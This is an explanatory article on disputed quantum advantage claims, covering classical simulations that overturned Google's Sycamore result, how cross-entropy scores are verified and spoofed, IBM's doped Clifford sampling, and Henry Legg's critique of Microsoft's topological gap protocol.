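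IBM had replied two days before the paper came out, because a draft had leaked through a NASA server. In *Leveraging Secondary Storage to Simulate Deep 54-qubit Sycamore Circuits*, Pednault, Gunnels and colleagues (2019) proposed storing the nine quadrillion numbers in both the memory and the disks of Summit, an American supercomputer. They estimated that the job would take two and a half days and give the full, nearly error-free result, which is more than Sycamore produced. They didn't run it, and LaRose notes that nobody had done so five years later. In a blog post, *on quantum supremacy*, IBM argued that by the strictest definition Google had not met the goal.

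IBM's estimate of two and a half days is still about a thousand times longer than Sycamore's 200 seconds. *Superconducting Qubits* (2019), a review of the field, put Sycamore's lead at three to nine orders of magnitude, depending on the classical algorithm and hardware assumed. IBM had a good argument against the estimate of 10,000 years and against "supremacy" in the sense of a task that classical computers can't feasibly do, but it had not shown that any classical computer was faster.

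The methods that eventually caught up represent the circuit as a tensor network, a web of small tables of numbers with one table for each operation. Combining the tables gives the probability of a chosen string without storing all nine quadrillion numbers at once. The order in which a program combines the tables can greatly change how much computation is needed, so much of the progress came from finding better orders.

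In March 2021, Pan and Zhang used this approach in *Simulating the Sycamore quantum supremacy circuits* to produce a million strings in five days on 60 graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. The strings scored 0.739, far above Sycamore's 0.002, but they were not independent, because the method gave 32 of the 53 bits the same values in every string.

Pan, Chen and Zhang (2021), in *Solving the Sampling Problem of the Sycamore Quantum Circuits*, removed that flaw eight months later. They also pointed out that Google's estimate of 10,000 years applied to one algorithm and was not a theoretical limit. Their method exploited Sycamore's errors. They broke eight connections in the network, which removed four two-qubit operations. Each break makes the calculation easier and halves the fidelity, so eight breaks leave 1/256, or about 0.39%. Further shortcuts lowered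 the fidelity to 0.37%, which was still higher than Sycamore's. The calculation took about 15 hours, and the team estimated that a much larger supercomputer could finish it in a few dozen seconds.

LaRose calls this a "weak refutation", meaning evidence that a classical computer available in the near future could match the experiment. He reserves "strong refutation" for a classical simulation that finishes sooner than the quantum computer did. Google's researchers then lowered their estimate. *Phase Transitions in Random Circuit Sampling* (2023) put the running time of the 2019 task at 6 seconds on Frontier, a newer American supercomputer.

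LaRose dates the first strong refutation to June 2024, when Zhao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Leapfrogging Sycamore*, produced three million independent strings in 86.4 seconds, while Sycamore took 600 seconds. They used 13.7 kilowatt-hours of electricity, more than the 4.3 used to cool Sycamore. A month later, Fu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Energetic Superiority Through System-Level Quantum Circuit Simulation*, used less time and less energy than Sycamore.

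| Date | Method | Hardware | Classical time | What it reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Google's estimate, Arute and colleagues | Supercomputer | 10,000 years | Nothing: an estimate for a million samples |
| October 2019 | Full state kept on disk, Pednault and colleagues | Summit | 2.5 days | Nothing: an estimate for the complete output |
| March 2021 | Tensor network, Pan and Zhang | 60 GPUs | 5 days | A million correlated strings, score 0.739 |
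| November 2021 | Tensor network with broken connections, Pan and colleagues | 512 GPUs | 15 hours | About a million independent strings, fidelity 0.37% |
| 2023 | Tensor network, *Phase Transitions in Random Circuit Sampling* | Frontier | 6 seconds | Nothing: an estimate for a million samples |
| June 2024 | Partial tensor network plus selection of strings, Zhao and colleagues | 1,432 GPUs | 86.4 seconds | Three million independent strings, score 0.002 |
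| July 2024 | Larger tensor network, Fu and colleagues | Up to 2,304 GPUs | 14.2 seconds | Sycamore's task at fidelity 0.2% |

### The computer assumed in an estimate

Estimates for later experiments vary just as widely, partly because they assume different computers. In its 2023 paper, Google also announced a new experiment with 67 qubits and 32 cycles. The estimated time to simulate it classically was 10 trillion years if each GPU had to work within its own memory, 10,000 years if Frontier could pool all its main memory, and 12 years if it could also use all its disk storage. The two lower estimates ignore the time needed to move data, so they are probably too low. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of nearly a trillion, so quoting a single figure means choosing which computer to assume.

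Classical estimates can also differ because they cover tasks of different sizes. *Quantum Computational Advantage via 60-Qubit 24-Cycle Random Circuit Sampling* (2021) reported that a Chinese team's Zuchongzhi processor had done in 4.2 hours what would take Summit 48,000 years. That estimate was for 70 million strings. Google's 2023 table gives the same experiment 40 days on Frontier, but for one million strings. Scaled up to 70 million, Google's figure is nearly eight years, so the estimate fell by a factor of about 6,000, thanks to better algorithms and a faster supercomputer. Without the scaling, the drop would appear to be a factor of over 400,000.

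Some newer papers state these assumptions more openly. *Establishing a New Benchmark in Quantum Computational Advantage* (2024) reports an 83-qubit experiment on a later Zuchongzhi chip and estimates that the classical computation would take 6.4 billion years on Frontier, or 57 million years on a machine with practically unlimited memory. *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (2026) estimates 280,000 years for one of its 78-qubit circuits, but states that this is "not a lower bound on the cost of matching the reported score".

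### What a refutation has to reproduce

A classical challenger should at least simulate the circuits the quantum computer ran. In February 2020, researchers simulated 54-qubit, 20-cycle circuits at Sycamore's fidelity in under 48 hours on a single processor core. LaRose explains that this didn't refute Google's claim because the circuits used a two-qubit operation that was easier to simulate, and the method couldn't reach the same fidelity with one as hard as Google's.

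Specialists sometimes disagree about what a simulation did. In 2021 a Chinese group reported a run of 304 seconds on the Sunway supercomputer. Zhao and colleagues say it produced a million correlated samples for Google's task, as do Fu and colleagues. LaRose and *Quantum Advantage* (2026), a review of tensor-network methods, say it produced a single string from circuits that Google never ran. A chart that shows only the time does not distinguish between these very different achievements.

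The June 2024 refutation was open to the objection that it matched Sycamore's score but not its fidelity. Zhao and colleagues generated groups of 1,024 candidate strings, roughly estimated each string's probability, and kept the most probable ones. This selection multiplied the score by about seven, so they needed to complete only 0.03% of the full calculation. Their fidelity was about 0.018%, less than a tenth of Sycamore's. They therefore succeeded if the task is to reach the score, but not if it is to imitate the quantum state as faithfully as Sycamore did. The 14.2-second run reached a fidelity of 0.2% without selecting strings, so the objection no longer matters for the 2019 claim.

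Deciding what counts as the same task is harder when an experiment measures many physical quantities. The Canadian company D-Wave makes quantum annealers, machines that slowly change the magnetic conditions acting on their qubits. LaRose lists D-Wave's claim, first posted in March 2024 and involving up to 567 qubits, as unrefuted at the end of that year. *Science* published it in March 2025 as *Beyond-classical computation in quantum simulation*. King and colleagues simulated how disordered magnets called spin glasses behave when conditions change quickly, and D-Wave said that Frontier would need nearly a million years to match the results.

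Two groups challenged the claim that same month. Joseph Tindall and colleagues at the Flatiron Institute in New York used tensor networks to simulate hundreds of spins with modest computing resources. Linda Mauron and Giuseppe Carleo, at EPFL in Switzerland, used a different method on up to 128 spins in three dimensions and reported errors comparable to those of D-Wave's annealer. King and colleagues replied that the Flatiron simulations were impressive and in some cases more accurate than the annealer's. But they said the Flatiron group had not attempted the most complex arrangement of spins, the largest three-dimensional systems or the longest runs, and had not calculated some of the more complicated quantities.

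The reply is fair, because simulating the easier cases doesn't show that classical computers can simulate the hardest ones. But the challenges did narrow the claim, since classical computers could handle a good part of what D-Wave had presented as beyond them. If D-Wave had listed in advance the cases it considered beyond classical computers, both sides could have agreed on how much of the claim still held.

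Google reported in October 2025 that its 65-qubit Quantum Echoes calculation was 13,000 times faster than a classical one. According to *The NISQ Trap* (Hagar, 2026), Google's supplement describes a classical shortcut that would take minutes to hours per circuit on the Frontier supercomputer, against 2.1 hours for the quantum computer. Google ruled out the shortcut because nobody can check its error at 65 qubits. That standard is reasonable, but the quantum result also relies on checks at smaller sizes, and much of the reported speedup depends on the choice of standard.

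### A running record

Arguing over such claims in papers is slow. In November 2025 IBM launched the Quantum Advantage Tracker, an open website, with the companies Algorithmiq and BlueQubit and researchers at the Flatiron Institute. Anyone can submit a candidate result, and others can respond with a better classical or quantum one, so readers can see who is ahead on each problem.

*Benchmarking quantum advantage*, the introduction to the Quantum Advantage Tracker site, defines advantage as doing a task more efficiently, cheaply or accurately than "is known to be possible" with classical computers alone. It calls advantage a hypothesis to test and sorts submissions into three categories by how others can check them. The first is for estimates of a physical quantity that come with rigorous error bars. The second is for "variational" problems, such as finding a system's lowest energy. A valid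 answer to these can never fall below the true value, so the lower of two valid answers is better even if nobody knows the exact solution. The third is for problems whose answers a classical computer can check without simulating the whole quantum process.

IBM's *Quantum Advantage Tracker* includes an example of how quickly a quantum computer can lose its lead over classical methods. BlueQubit worked with "peaked" circuits, which look random but produce one string far more often than any other. The designer knows the string in advance, so checking the answer is easy. In October 2025 a Quantinuum quantum computer found the string in about two hours, and BlueQubit estimated that its classical method would need 3.2 million years. In December an IBM machine took under 12 minutes on a circuit that was estimated to take almost four months classically. By February 2026 new classical methods could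 solve BlueQubit's problems in anywhere from a few seconds to an hour.

IBM makes quantum computers, so it has an interest in how people judge these claims, but its record includes a case in which its own machine lost the lead. The Tracker had about 30 submissions when that account was written. It isn't a test of whether quantum advantage has been reached, and an entry may be at the top only because few people have tried to beat it.

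### Hagar's charge and Aaronson's reply

In *The NISQ Trap* (July 2026), Amit Hagar, a philosopher of science at Indiana University, argues that every flagship demonstration on today's noisy quantum machines, with Quantum Echoes the only clear exception, was successfully challenged within eighteen months. In each case, he says, someone reproduced the result classically, showed that it relied on a structure classical computers can exploit, or proved that such circuits are easy to simulate.

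Hagar attributes the overturned claims to the limits of noisy hardware, which can run only short circuits or circuits with a convenient mathematical structure, the kinds that classical methods handle best. On this view, the solution is a computer that corrects its own errors.

A claim from May 2026 fits his account well. The company Q-CTRL announced a 3,000-fold speed-up in simulating electrons along a line. The simulation took two minutes on an IBM quantum processor, compared with 100 hours on one rented cloud machine without a GPU. Hagar recounts in *The Currency Drift* that a competitor reproduced the result within days, in about five minutes on a laptop. Q-CTRL objected that this covered only the simpler measurements. In June another company, Multiverse Computing, simulated the harder part as well, in about 100 minutes on a GPU. Neither was faster than the quantum processor, but the laptop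 result had cut its lead on the simpler measurements from 3,000-fold to about 2.5-fold. Q-CTRL had warned in its paper that GPUs or better algorithms might close the gap, while in its press release it wrote of "practical quantum advantage".

Hagar's eighteen-month figure is less secure. The weak refutation of the 2019 claim took two years and twelve days. That claim fits the figure only if one counts Pan and Zhang's correlated strings, which didn't reproduce the task. Google's 67-qubit experiment, announced in April 2023, was still unrefuted when LaRose reviewed it more than nineteen months later. *The NISQ Trap* also never defines "flagship". LaRose's assessment is milder. Of the eleven claims he lists, classical researchers had refuted two, weakly refuted four and challenged two by December 2024, and the other three still stood.

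The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied within days in *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail*. He argues that sampling experiments began about two years earlier to clearly beat what existing classical computers can easily simulate, barring a breakthrough in classical algorithms. Deep random circuits of around 100 qubits, like those run by Google and Quantinuum, still look "pretty hopeless" for any current classical method. Quantinuum's machine also makes far fewer errors than Sycamore did. That weakens the method that worked in 2021, because a challenger can no longer save effort by settling for 0.2% fidelity.

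Hagar and Aaronson disagree most directly about Google's newer Willow chip. Hagar considers the chip's December 2024 sampling claim closed because of a theorem published ten months later, although he acknowledges that nobody has reproduced the samples. Aaronson objected that the running time of the theorem's algorithm grows exponentially with the number of cycles. Hagar replied in the comments that a later result in the same paper avoids this if correlations in the noisy system decay fast enough. He also said it was an open question whether the algorithm would be practical for current experiments.

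That concession gives Aaronson the stronger argument on sampling. A theorem about how the required computation grows as circuits get larger matters a great deal for the long-term prospects of noisy machines, but it doesn't provide a classical computer that can do what Willow did. Hagar is more convincing about the general pattern, since most claims have shrunk under scrutiny. Aaronson's position holds only until someone finds a better classical algorithm.

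### Dating the claim

A claim of quantum advantage is much more likely to remain true if it includes a date and a specific classical comparison. "In October 2019 Sycamore was about a thousand times faster than the best published estimate for Summit" is still true, whatever classical algorithms are found later. The broader claim that "no classical computer can do this" was already in doubt before Google's paper came out. A claim should also specify whether anyone ran the classical computation, and whether the comparison is in time, energy or accuracy. Hagar cites a paper from January 2026 that defines an "energetic advantage", which a quantum computer can have even if it is slower than the classical computer it is compared with.

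The comparator is likely to improve, especially in the first few years, when a famous claim gives people a reason to attack it. Google helped its challengers by publishing its exact circuits and samples, and LaRose credits that decision with speeding up the work that overturned the claim. When the comparator is revised, a quantum team loses a record. If a threshold that carries legal or safety duties relies on a comparator, the people who write it also have to decide whether those duties change when the comparator does.

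## How to check a quantum result that cannot be recomputed

To show quantum advantage, a quantum computer must beat the best classical method and also give the right answer. Repeating the calculation on a trusted classical machine can't confirm both. If the classical machine can produce the answer in a reasonable time, the quantum computer has no advantage, and if it can't, there is nothing to compare the quantum answer with. Hagar, in *The Quantum Advantage Bind*, likens this to a footrace in which the referee is the other runner, who can time the winner only by keeping up, in which case nobody has won.

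Some results are easy to check even if they were hard to compute. For example, anyone can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them. Random circuit sampling has no similarly easy check, so experimenters rely on indirect evidence that the machine worked.

### The cross-entropy score

The usual evidence is the linear cross-entropy score:

F = 2ⁿ × (mean ideal probability of the observed strings) − 1

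Here n is the number of qubits, and a string's ideal probability is the chance that an error-free machine would produce it. There are 2ⁿ possible strings, so strings chosen uniformly at random have an average ideal probability of 1/2ⁿ and score about zero.

Suppose a two-qubit circuit should produce 00 with probability 1/2, 01 with probability 1/4, and 10 and 11 with probability 1/8 each. In eight runs, a perfect machine would typically give 00 four times, 01 twice, and 10 and 11 once each. The ideal probabilities of those eight strings average 0.344, so the score is 4 × 0.344 − 1, or about 0.375. A broken machine that gives each string twice scores zero. A machine that works half the time and otherwise gives random strings scores about 0.19, half the perfect machine's score.

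In large random circuits, the ideal probabilities follow a predictable spread called the Porter–Thomas distribution, so a perfect machine scores about 1. If errors turn the output into random strings, the score is roughly the fraction of runs without an error. PostQuantum's *IBM Declares a “Quantum Advantage Era.” The Three Papers Make Different Claims* (2026), an analysis by the security consultant Marin Ivezic, gives Google's 2019 score as about 0.002, which would mean that about one run in 500 was free of errors. With a million strings, chance alone typically moves the score by about 0.001, so a team needs several million to distinguish 0.002 clearly from zero.

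### From simplified circuits to the full one

Calculating the score requires the ideal probabilities, which nobody could compute for Google's largest circuits in 2019, so Google tested its method on simplified versions. In a "patch" circuit, the experimenters leave out every two-qubit operation that would link one part of the chip to another, so a classical computer can simulate the parts separately. In an "elided" circuit, they leave out only some of these operations, which makes the circuit harder to simulate but more like the full one.

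The experimenters can also predict the score by multiplying the reliabilities of all the operations. If each of 1,000 operations works 99.5% of the time, the whole circuit runs without error about 0.7% of the time. When the prediction matches the scores of the simplified circuits, the experimenters assume it also holds for the full circuit. IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* calls this kind of estimate a "proxy of a proxy". IBM was promoting a rival method, but the description is fair, because the score is a proxy for the fidelity and the simplified circuits are a proxy for the full one.

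*Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions for treating the score as a fidelity. The noise must be weak enough, similar across the chip and independent from one moment to the next. Even then, errors in reading out the qubits can make the score higher than the fidelity. Extrapolating from circuits with some operations removed also assumes that those operations add no new kind of error. If operations disturb one another when many run at once, a circuit without some of them will perform better than the full circuit.

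The evidence for these assumptions came up in the comments on Aaronson's reply to Hagar. Aaronson wrote that experiments in several laboratories had found fidelity falling just as the simple multiplication predicts. The mathematician Gil Kalai, a long-standing sceptic of quantum computing, objected that fidelity estimates the chance of no error, so it doesn't show whether errors come in clusters. Clustering matters for error correction, but the cross-entropy extrapolation needs only the chance of no error, which Aaronson's evidence addresses. Kalai also complained that Google had never released the reliabilities of its individual operations. This is a more serious problem for the 2019 score, because outsiders can't repeat the multiplication without those figures.

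### Good scores without the right samples

"Spoofing" means getting a good score without doing the task. In the two-qubit example, a program that prints 00 every time scores 4 × 1/2 − 1 = 1, well above the 0.375 of a perfect machine.

Pan and Zhang's correlated strings of March 2021 had a similar effect on a much larger scale, scoring about 370 times as high as Sycamore. Zhao and colleagues also raised their score by keeping only the likeliest string from each group of 1,024. If they had known the probabilities perfectly, this method would have scored about 6.5, compared with 1 for a perfect machine. They knew the probabilities only roughly, but the selection still let them match Sycamore's score with a much lower fidelity.

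Both methods work because the score is an average, and very different sets of strings can have the same average. Changing the statistic doesn't necessarily prevent spoofing. *Classically Spoofing System Linear Cross Entropy Score Benchmarking* (Tanggara, Gu and Bharti, 2024) describes an attack on a related score. PostQuantum reports on a July 2026 preprint by Oh, whose "frozen-tree" algorithm reproduces the overall statistics of random circuit sampling without simulating any particular circuit.

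### Whether the certificate is circular

Aaronson and Hagar agree that verification is the main weakness of the sampling experiments. Aaronson wrote that checking the samples directly seems just as intractable for a classical computer as spoofing them. They disagree about what the extrapolated score can show.

Aaronson argued that Google's and Quantinuum's experiments were not noisy enough to be easy to simulate, because the teams could still extract a cross-entropy signal. Hagar replied that a noisy circuit can give a signal and still be easy to simulate, and that at this scale the signal itself depends on extrapolation and assumed error models. He called the argument circular because it uses the disputed signal to show that the experiments are too hard for classical computers to simulate. Aaronson answered that scientists needn't wait for a direct test when a well-tested theory strongly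 predicts the result. Hagar responded that quantum mechanics doesn't determine how noise behaves in a large machine. He cited a 2026 experiment in which a model that allowed for errors correlated over time predicted a chip's behaviour seven times better than models with independent errors.

Hagar is right that the noise assumption is empirical and that a team can't use the full-scale score to prove it, but "circular" is too strong. In the experimenters' regress over gravitational waves, people could judge a detector only by the result in dispute. A quantum team can test its noise assumption separately, on larger and larger circuits that classical computers can still simulate, and better classical methods may later reach the full circuit. Until then, the extrapolation could still be wrong.

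Hagar says the wider bind has applied to every demonstration so far, but he doesn't present it as a law. He acknowledges that theorists have designed cryptographic protocols for checking a quantum computer without simulating it, although no advantage demonstration has used one. His claim is still too broad, because the designers of the peaked circuits on the Quantum Advantage Tracker could compare the machine's answer with the string they had planted, without simulating anything. However, a classical program may also find the planted string, as later happened with these circuits. An earlier scheme, which hid a secret structure in the circuit for the checker to look for, failed in the same way, according to *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (Qiu, Qing and colleagues, 2026).

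### A number that another machine can repeat

Google's Quantum Echoes experiment of October 2025 measured a physical quantity instead of producing samples. The machine runs a circuit forwards, disturbs one qubit, runs the circuit backwards and measures another qubit to see how far the disturbance has spread. The result is an average over many runs. A second good machine should get the same average, whereas two good machines sampling from the same random circuit will give different strings. Aaronson considers the experiment a strong candidate for verifiable quantum advantage.

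Google's confidence in its 65-qubit result also depended on checks at smaller sizes. The measurement can be repeated, but until a second machine runs the same circuits, the step to full scale remains an extrapolation. Agreement between the two machines would rule out faults peculiar to one of them but not errors they share, so a second machine with a different design would provide a better test.

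### Checks built into the circuit

On 30 July 2026 IBM announced three papers, which it presented as demonstrations of quantum advantage. Its research director, Jay Gambetta, said the field was "firmly in the quantum advantage era". The main paper, by Martiel and colleagues at IBM and the University of Chicago, introduced doped Clifford sampling, which bounds the fidelity of a hard circuit by measuring the fidelity of an easy one.

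The easy circuit contains only Clifford gates, which classical computers can simulate efficiently even with many qubits. Its output has many stabilizers, which are joint measurements whose results theory predicts with certainty. The team measures a random selection of them, and the average agreement with the predictions gives the fidelity. This step needs no assumption about the noise. Additional "check" qubits detect many of the errors during a run, and the team discards every run in which a check fails. In the revised version of the experiment, with 64 qubits, the team kept only about one run in 2,600 and measured a fidelity of 0.38.

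The team then makes the circuit hard by adding T gates, which are not Clifford gates. It places them only where they leave the checks undisturbed, so the checks catch the same errors as before. The fidelity can then fall only because of errors that did no damage in the easy circuit but may do some in the hard one:

F_hard ≥ F_easy − P(harmless error, given that the run passed the checks)

The team estimated from simulated errors that this could lower the fidelity by at most about 0.01. After allowing for statistical uncertainty, it concluded with 95% confidence that the hard circuit, which has 314 T gates, had a fidelity of at least 0.349.

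The bound depends on assumptions about the hardware. The noise must consist of random errors of a standard type, and the team randomised the operations to make this more likely. The noise must also be the same in both circuits, and the T gates must add none. The last condition is plausible, because the machine implements a T gate by changing a reference frame in software. But the checks would not detect a pure error of the same type as the T gates, even though it would lower the fidelity. The team therefore tested the bound where other methods still worked. They measured the fidelity directly with 5 T gates and used the cross-entropy score with 75. Both tests supported the bound.

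An outside group then tested the method at full scale. The July version had used 70 qubits in an open line and 468 T gates, with a fidelity bound of 0.284. In August, Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026), in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, used the open-line layout to calculate the ideal probabilities of all 2,051 published strings in 37.3 minutes on 256 GPUs. A logarithmic version of the cross-entropy score was 0.350 (95% interval 0.298 to 0.403), which is consistent with the bound. This check has its own noise assumptions, but it supports the view that a certificate can be sound before anyone can test it. It also fits Hagar's bind, since the group estimated that producing classical samples of comparable quality would take 10.6 minutes, less than the 16.1 minutes IBM's machine took.

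The claim for the 64-qubit version, which joined the qubits in a ring, held until November. Qiu and colleagues then produced the same number of samples on eight GPUs in 864 seconds, compared with 870 for the quantum computer. They certified a fidelity of at least 0.908 for their own samples by recalculating 64 of them, chosen beforehand, at higher precision.

Their explanation shows that the method has a weakness, because good checks leave few places for T gates, especially early in the circuit. Only one of the 314 T gates was in the first 50 of the 73 layers, and T gates near the end make a classical simulation only slightly harder. IBM's team responded with a circuit that has 35 T gates in its first half, too many for Qiu and colleagues' method to simulate. But it has 7 checks instead of 12, and a certified fidelity of only 0.162. Qiu and colleagues caution that this trade-off isn't universal,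 since some circuits have many T gates without any loss of certified fidelity. Still, a team that uses these checks has to show that they haven't made the circuit easy to simulate.

### Agreement between methods

The other two papers estimate physical quantities, and both teams rely on "error mitigation", which corrects a result for the estimated effect of noise. PostQuantum describes both experiments.

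The company Qedma, working with BlueQubit and the Japanese research institute RIKEN, used up to 74 qubits on IBM hardware to simulate a magnetic system under repeated pulses. The team had exact classical answers for up to 35 qubits. At 51 qubits, two large calculations on the Fugaku supercomputer began to disagree with each other after about seven pulses and clearly departed from the quantum results at around the fifteenth. The team then reproduced the signal at selected points on Quantinuum's machines, which use trapped ions instead of IBM's superconducting circuits. This is good evidence against a fault peculiar to IBM's hardware. But the Quantinuum check doesn't cover the 74-qubit experiment, and the results for the longest runs depend on an extrapolation that the team acknowledges can introduce bias.

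Algorithmiq's 56-qubit experiment measured an operator Loschmidt echo, which tracks how information spreads through a disordered system. The team repeated the measurement under five noise conditions on two processors and got corrected values within 0.03 of one another. The agreement shows that the correction is stable, but all five values could still be wrong in the same direction. The team gives no limit on how far the corrected value may be from the true value.

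The following values from the Quantum Advantage Tracker's *Advantage trackers* page show why such a limit matters. They are for the same kind of quantity in other circuits.

| Circuit | Quantum computers | Classical: Monte Carlo | Classical: tensor network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 qubits, 648 gates | 0.824 | 0.808 | 0.822 |
| 49 qubits, 1,296 gates | 0.649 to 0.662 | 0.619 | 0.882 |
| 70 qubits, 1,872 gates | 0.673 | 0.614 | 0.874 |

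All the methods nearly agree on the smallest circuit. On the larger two, the tensor network gives much higher values, while the Monte Carlo method, which ran on a single Apple computer, stays within about 0.06 of the quantum results. Entries in this section of the Tracker are supposed to include rigorous error bars, but none does. Without them, nobody can tell whether the remaining gap comes from the quantum computer or from the classical approximation. The disagreement among classical methods shows that at least some of them are inaccurate, but it doesn't show that the quantum value is correct.

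### What is proved and what has merely resisted attack

None of these teams has proved that classical computers can't match its particular experiment. Martiel and colleagues came closest. They proved that, if two unproven conjectures hold, no efficient classical method can sample from their family of circuits as the circuits grow. For the 64-qubit circuit, they estimated that the leading classical algorithms would fail, but said that better ones might succeed. Qiu and colleagues' result therefore overturned the practical claim without contradicting the theorem. The fidelity bound has a separate proof, which depends on the noise assumptions and not on whether the circuit is hard to simulate.

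The Qedma and Algorithmiq claims and the reported speed-up in Quantum Echoes all rest on the failure of the classical methods tested so far. Dominik Hangleiter, an ETH Zurich researcher quoted by PostQuantum, thought it appropriate for the Qedma and Algorithmiq teams to say only that their results seem hard to simulate. IBM's announcement of an "era" went further than those two papers.

### Stating the last step

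Anyone who uses a proxy should first validate it where the truth is known, and then state any extrapolation beyond that range as an assumption. For doped Clifford sampling, the validated range includes direct measurements with up to 5 T gates and a weaker check with 75. The claim for the 64-qubit circuit would then be "fidelity of at least 0.349, assuming that the noise with 314 T gates is the same as the noise without them". A critic can test that assumption without recomputing the answer. Validating the proxy over a wider range reduces the extrapolation, but the claim should still state the assumption until someone can check the full-scale result.

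## Tests and panels fixed in advance for qubits and new elements

When nobody can check a result directly, researchers can decide before an experiment what evidence would count. Microsoft wrote a pass-or-fail test for its quantum hardware. The international unions of chemistry and physics appoint panels to judge claims to new elements against published criteria. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has experts examine quantum companies' plans in confidence. Each method makes it harder to redefine success after the result is in, but a standard gives little protection if claimants can revise it.

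### What the topological gap protocol measures

Microsoft is trying to make qubits from thin semiconductor wires coated with a superconductor. Theory predicts that a very cold wire in a suitable magnetic field can enter a "topological" phase, in which each end has a zero-energy state called a Majorana zero mode. The pair could hold quantum information that a disturbance at one end would not destroy, so these qubits might make far fewer errors than existing ones.

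A Majorana zero mode should produce a peak in the conductance (how easily current flows) at the end of a wire at zero voltage, but impurities and ordinary electron states can produce the same peak, so the peak alone doesn't show that the wire is in the topological phase. In *Protocol to identify a topological superconducting phase in a three-terminal device*, Pikulin, van Heck and colleagues (2021) therefore proposed also checking whether the energy gap in the wire's interior closes and then reopens, as it should when the wire enters that phase. This gap is a range of energies at which no state carries current from one end of the wire to the other.

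The test is called the topological gap protocol. Researchers first scan a wide range of magnetic fields and control voltages for places where both ends of the wire show the peak. They then spend about a day measuring each promising area in detail. They apply a voltage at one end and measure how the current changes at the other, a quantity called the nonlocal conductance. If there is a gap, almost nothing should get across at low voltages. Because real measurements are noisy, the software needs a threshold below which it treats the signal as zero:

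threshold = 0.05 × largest nonlocal conductance in the data

The software reports a gap if the signal stays below this threshold up to about 10 microvolts. To pass, a device needs a region of at least seven adjoining data points with peaks at both ends and an open gap. The gap must also close along enough of the region's border. The region has to meet these conditions for at least half of the "cutter" settings, which control how strongly the wire connects to its leads. In 2023 Microsoft reported in *Physical Review B* that several devices had passed.

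The company estimated how often a pass would be wrong by running the protocol on simulated wires, whose true phase it could calculate. It concluded that if a device passes, there is less than an 8% chance that the region contains no topological phase. This figure is a false discovery rate (the share of passes that are wrong), not a false-positive rate (the share of regions with no topological phase that pass).

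The 8% is an upper limit, since the simulations produced no wrong passes. *Response to recent comments on Phys. Rev. B 107, 245423 (2023)* (Microsoft Quantum, 2025) gives a similar example in which all 39 passing regions were genuine and the upper limit was 9%. If 9% of passes were wrong, a run of 39 without an error would happen about once in forty tries.

Microsoft said the figure holds only if the simulated data follow the same statistical distribution as data from real devices. This condition matters because a false discovery rate depends on how common the topological phase is. Suppose the protocol passes half of all topological regions and 2% of ordinary ones. If 40% of the candidate regions are topological, about 6% of passes are wrong. If only 4% are topological, nearly half are wrong, even though the test is the same.

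### Legg's critique

*Comment on "InAs-Al hybrid devices passing the topological gap protocol"* (2025) describes the problems that Henry Legg, a physicist at the University of St Andrews, found when he ran Microsoft's published code on its published data. One wire, Device B, passes when the software analyses magnetic fields from 1.4 to 2.8 tesla but fails when the range is 1.8 to 2.8 tesla, even though the narrower range still includes the region that passed, at about 2 tesla.

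The result changes because the threshold depends on the largest value in the data. Suppose the largest nonlocal conductance is 0.04 units, so the threshold is 0.002, and the signal in the region of interest is 0.0015. The software treats that signal as zero and reports a gap. If someone trims the data and the largest remaining value is 0.02, the threshold falls to 0.001, and the software reports no gap for the same signal.

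In the 2023 paper, the widest range of magnetic fields was five times the narrowest, and two measurements of the same device had voltage ranges that differed by a factor of 2.5. The number of cutter settings varied from one to five. The spacing of the measurements could also affect the result, because the minimum size of a region is defined as a number of data points. Device C passes with its original data but fails if the software uses only every third magnetic field value. Legg found no clear explanation for these choices in the paper, and asked whether Microsoft had other data sets that it did not report.

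He also objected to a change in how the team defined "topological" in the simulations. The software calculates a number for each simulated data point, and a negative value indicates the topological phase. In 2021 the team required a value below −0.9, but in 2023 it accepted any value below zero, at either end of the wire and for any cutter setting. A passing region counted as correct if it contained at least one such point. By Legg's calculation, 37.7% of the points in the detailed simulations met the looser definition. The share fell to 20.1% if the value had to be negative at both ends for at least one cutter setting, and to 0.9% if it had to be negative at both ends for every setting.

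Legg found that Microsoft had analysed its real and simulated wires with different versions of the code. When he ran the version used on the real wires on the simulated data, it produced a false positive, although the 2023 paper had reported none.

In its April 2025 response, Microsoft Quantum conceded the difference in the code but said that the correct version gave only one false positive in about 700 regions. It explained that the ranges varied because the first scan determined where to look in detail and because wider ranges take longer to measure. When the team cut the field range of its simulations by 0.5 tesla, more than 80% of the regions remained and the false discovery rate stayed low. The team also wrote that it was "not surprising that the protocol and criterion evolved" between papers, referring to the definition. It put the topological share of the simulated area at about 11%.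 Legg's 37.7% covers only the areas the first scan had selected, so the two figures are compatible.

Microsoft's main argument is that individual results can shift while the overall error rate stays low. This is a good defence of the protocol as a way to find promising settings, but a weaker defence of the claim that a particular device has passed, because an average over simulated wires doesn't determine which of Device B's two results is right. Microsoft also said that it analyses all the data from each detailed measurement, which would rule out trimming the data to get a pass. Legg didn't show that the company had chosen its ranges to get the results it wanted, but the question wouldn't have come up if the company had published a rule for choosing them in advance.

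### The disputed *Nature* paper

In February 2025 Microsoft published a related experiment in *Nature* that measured a wire's parity, which is whether it contains an even or odd number of electrons. A Majorana qubit would store information in this parity. On the same day the company announced Majorana 1, a chip it described as powered by topological qubits. But the journal's editors stated in the peer-review file that the results were not evidence of Majorana zero modes in the devices, and that they were publishing the work for a device design that might allow future tests of such modes.

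Microsoft had used the gap protocol to decide where to measure parity. In June 2026, fifteen months after receiving it, *Nature* published a formal comment by Legg, *On the robustness of topological gap detection via transport*. He found that, for one device, the protocol reports a gap at one cutter setting but not at another, and that Microsoft had presented only the first result. He also found that the plotting program highlighted only the largest passing region, and that another part of the code paired positive and negative voltages incorrectly. With both faults corrected, Device B had more passing regions, and Microsoft had measured parity in one of the smaller ones. When a reviewer had asked whether there were regions where the experiment didn't work, Microsoft had answered that it had tested the only passing region within the range it explored.

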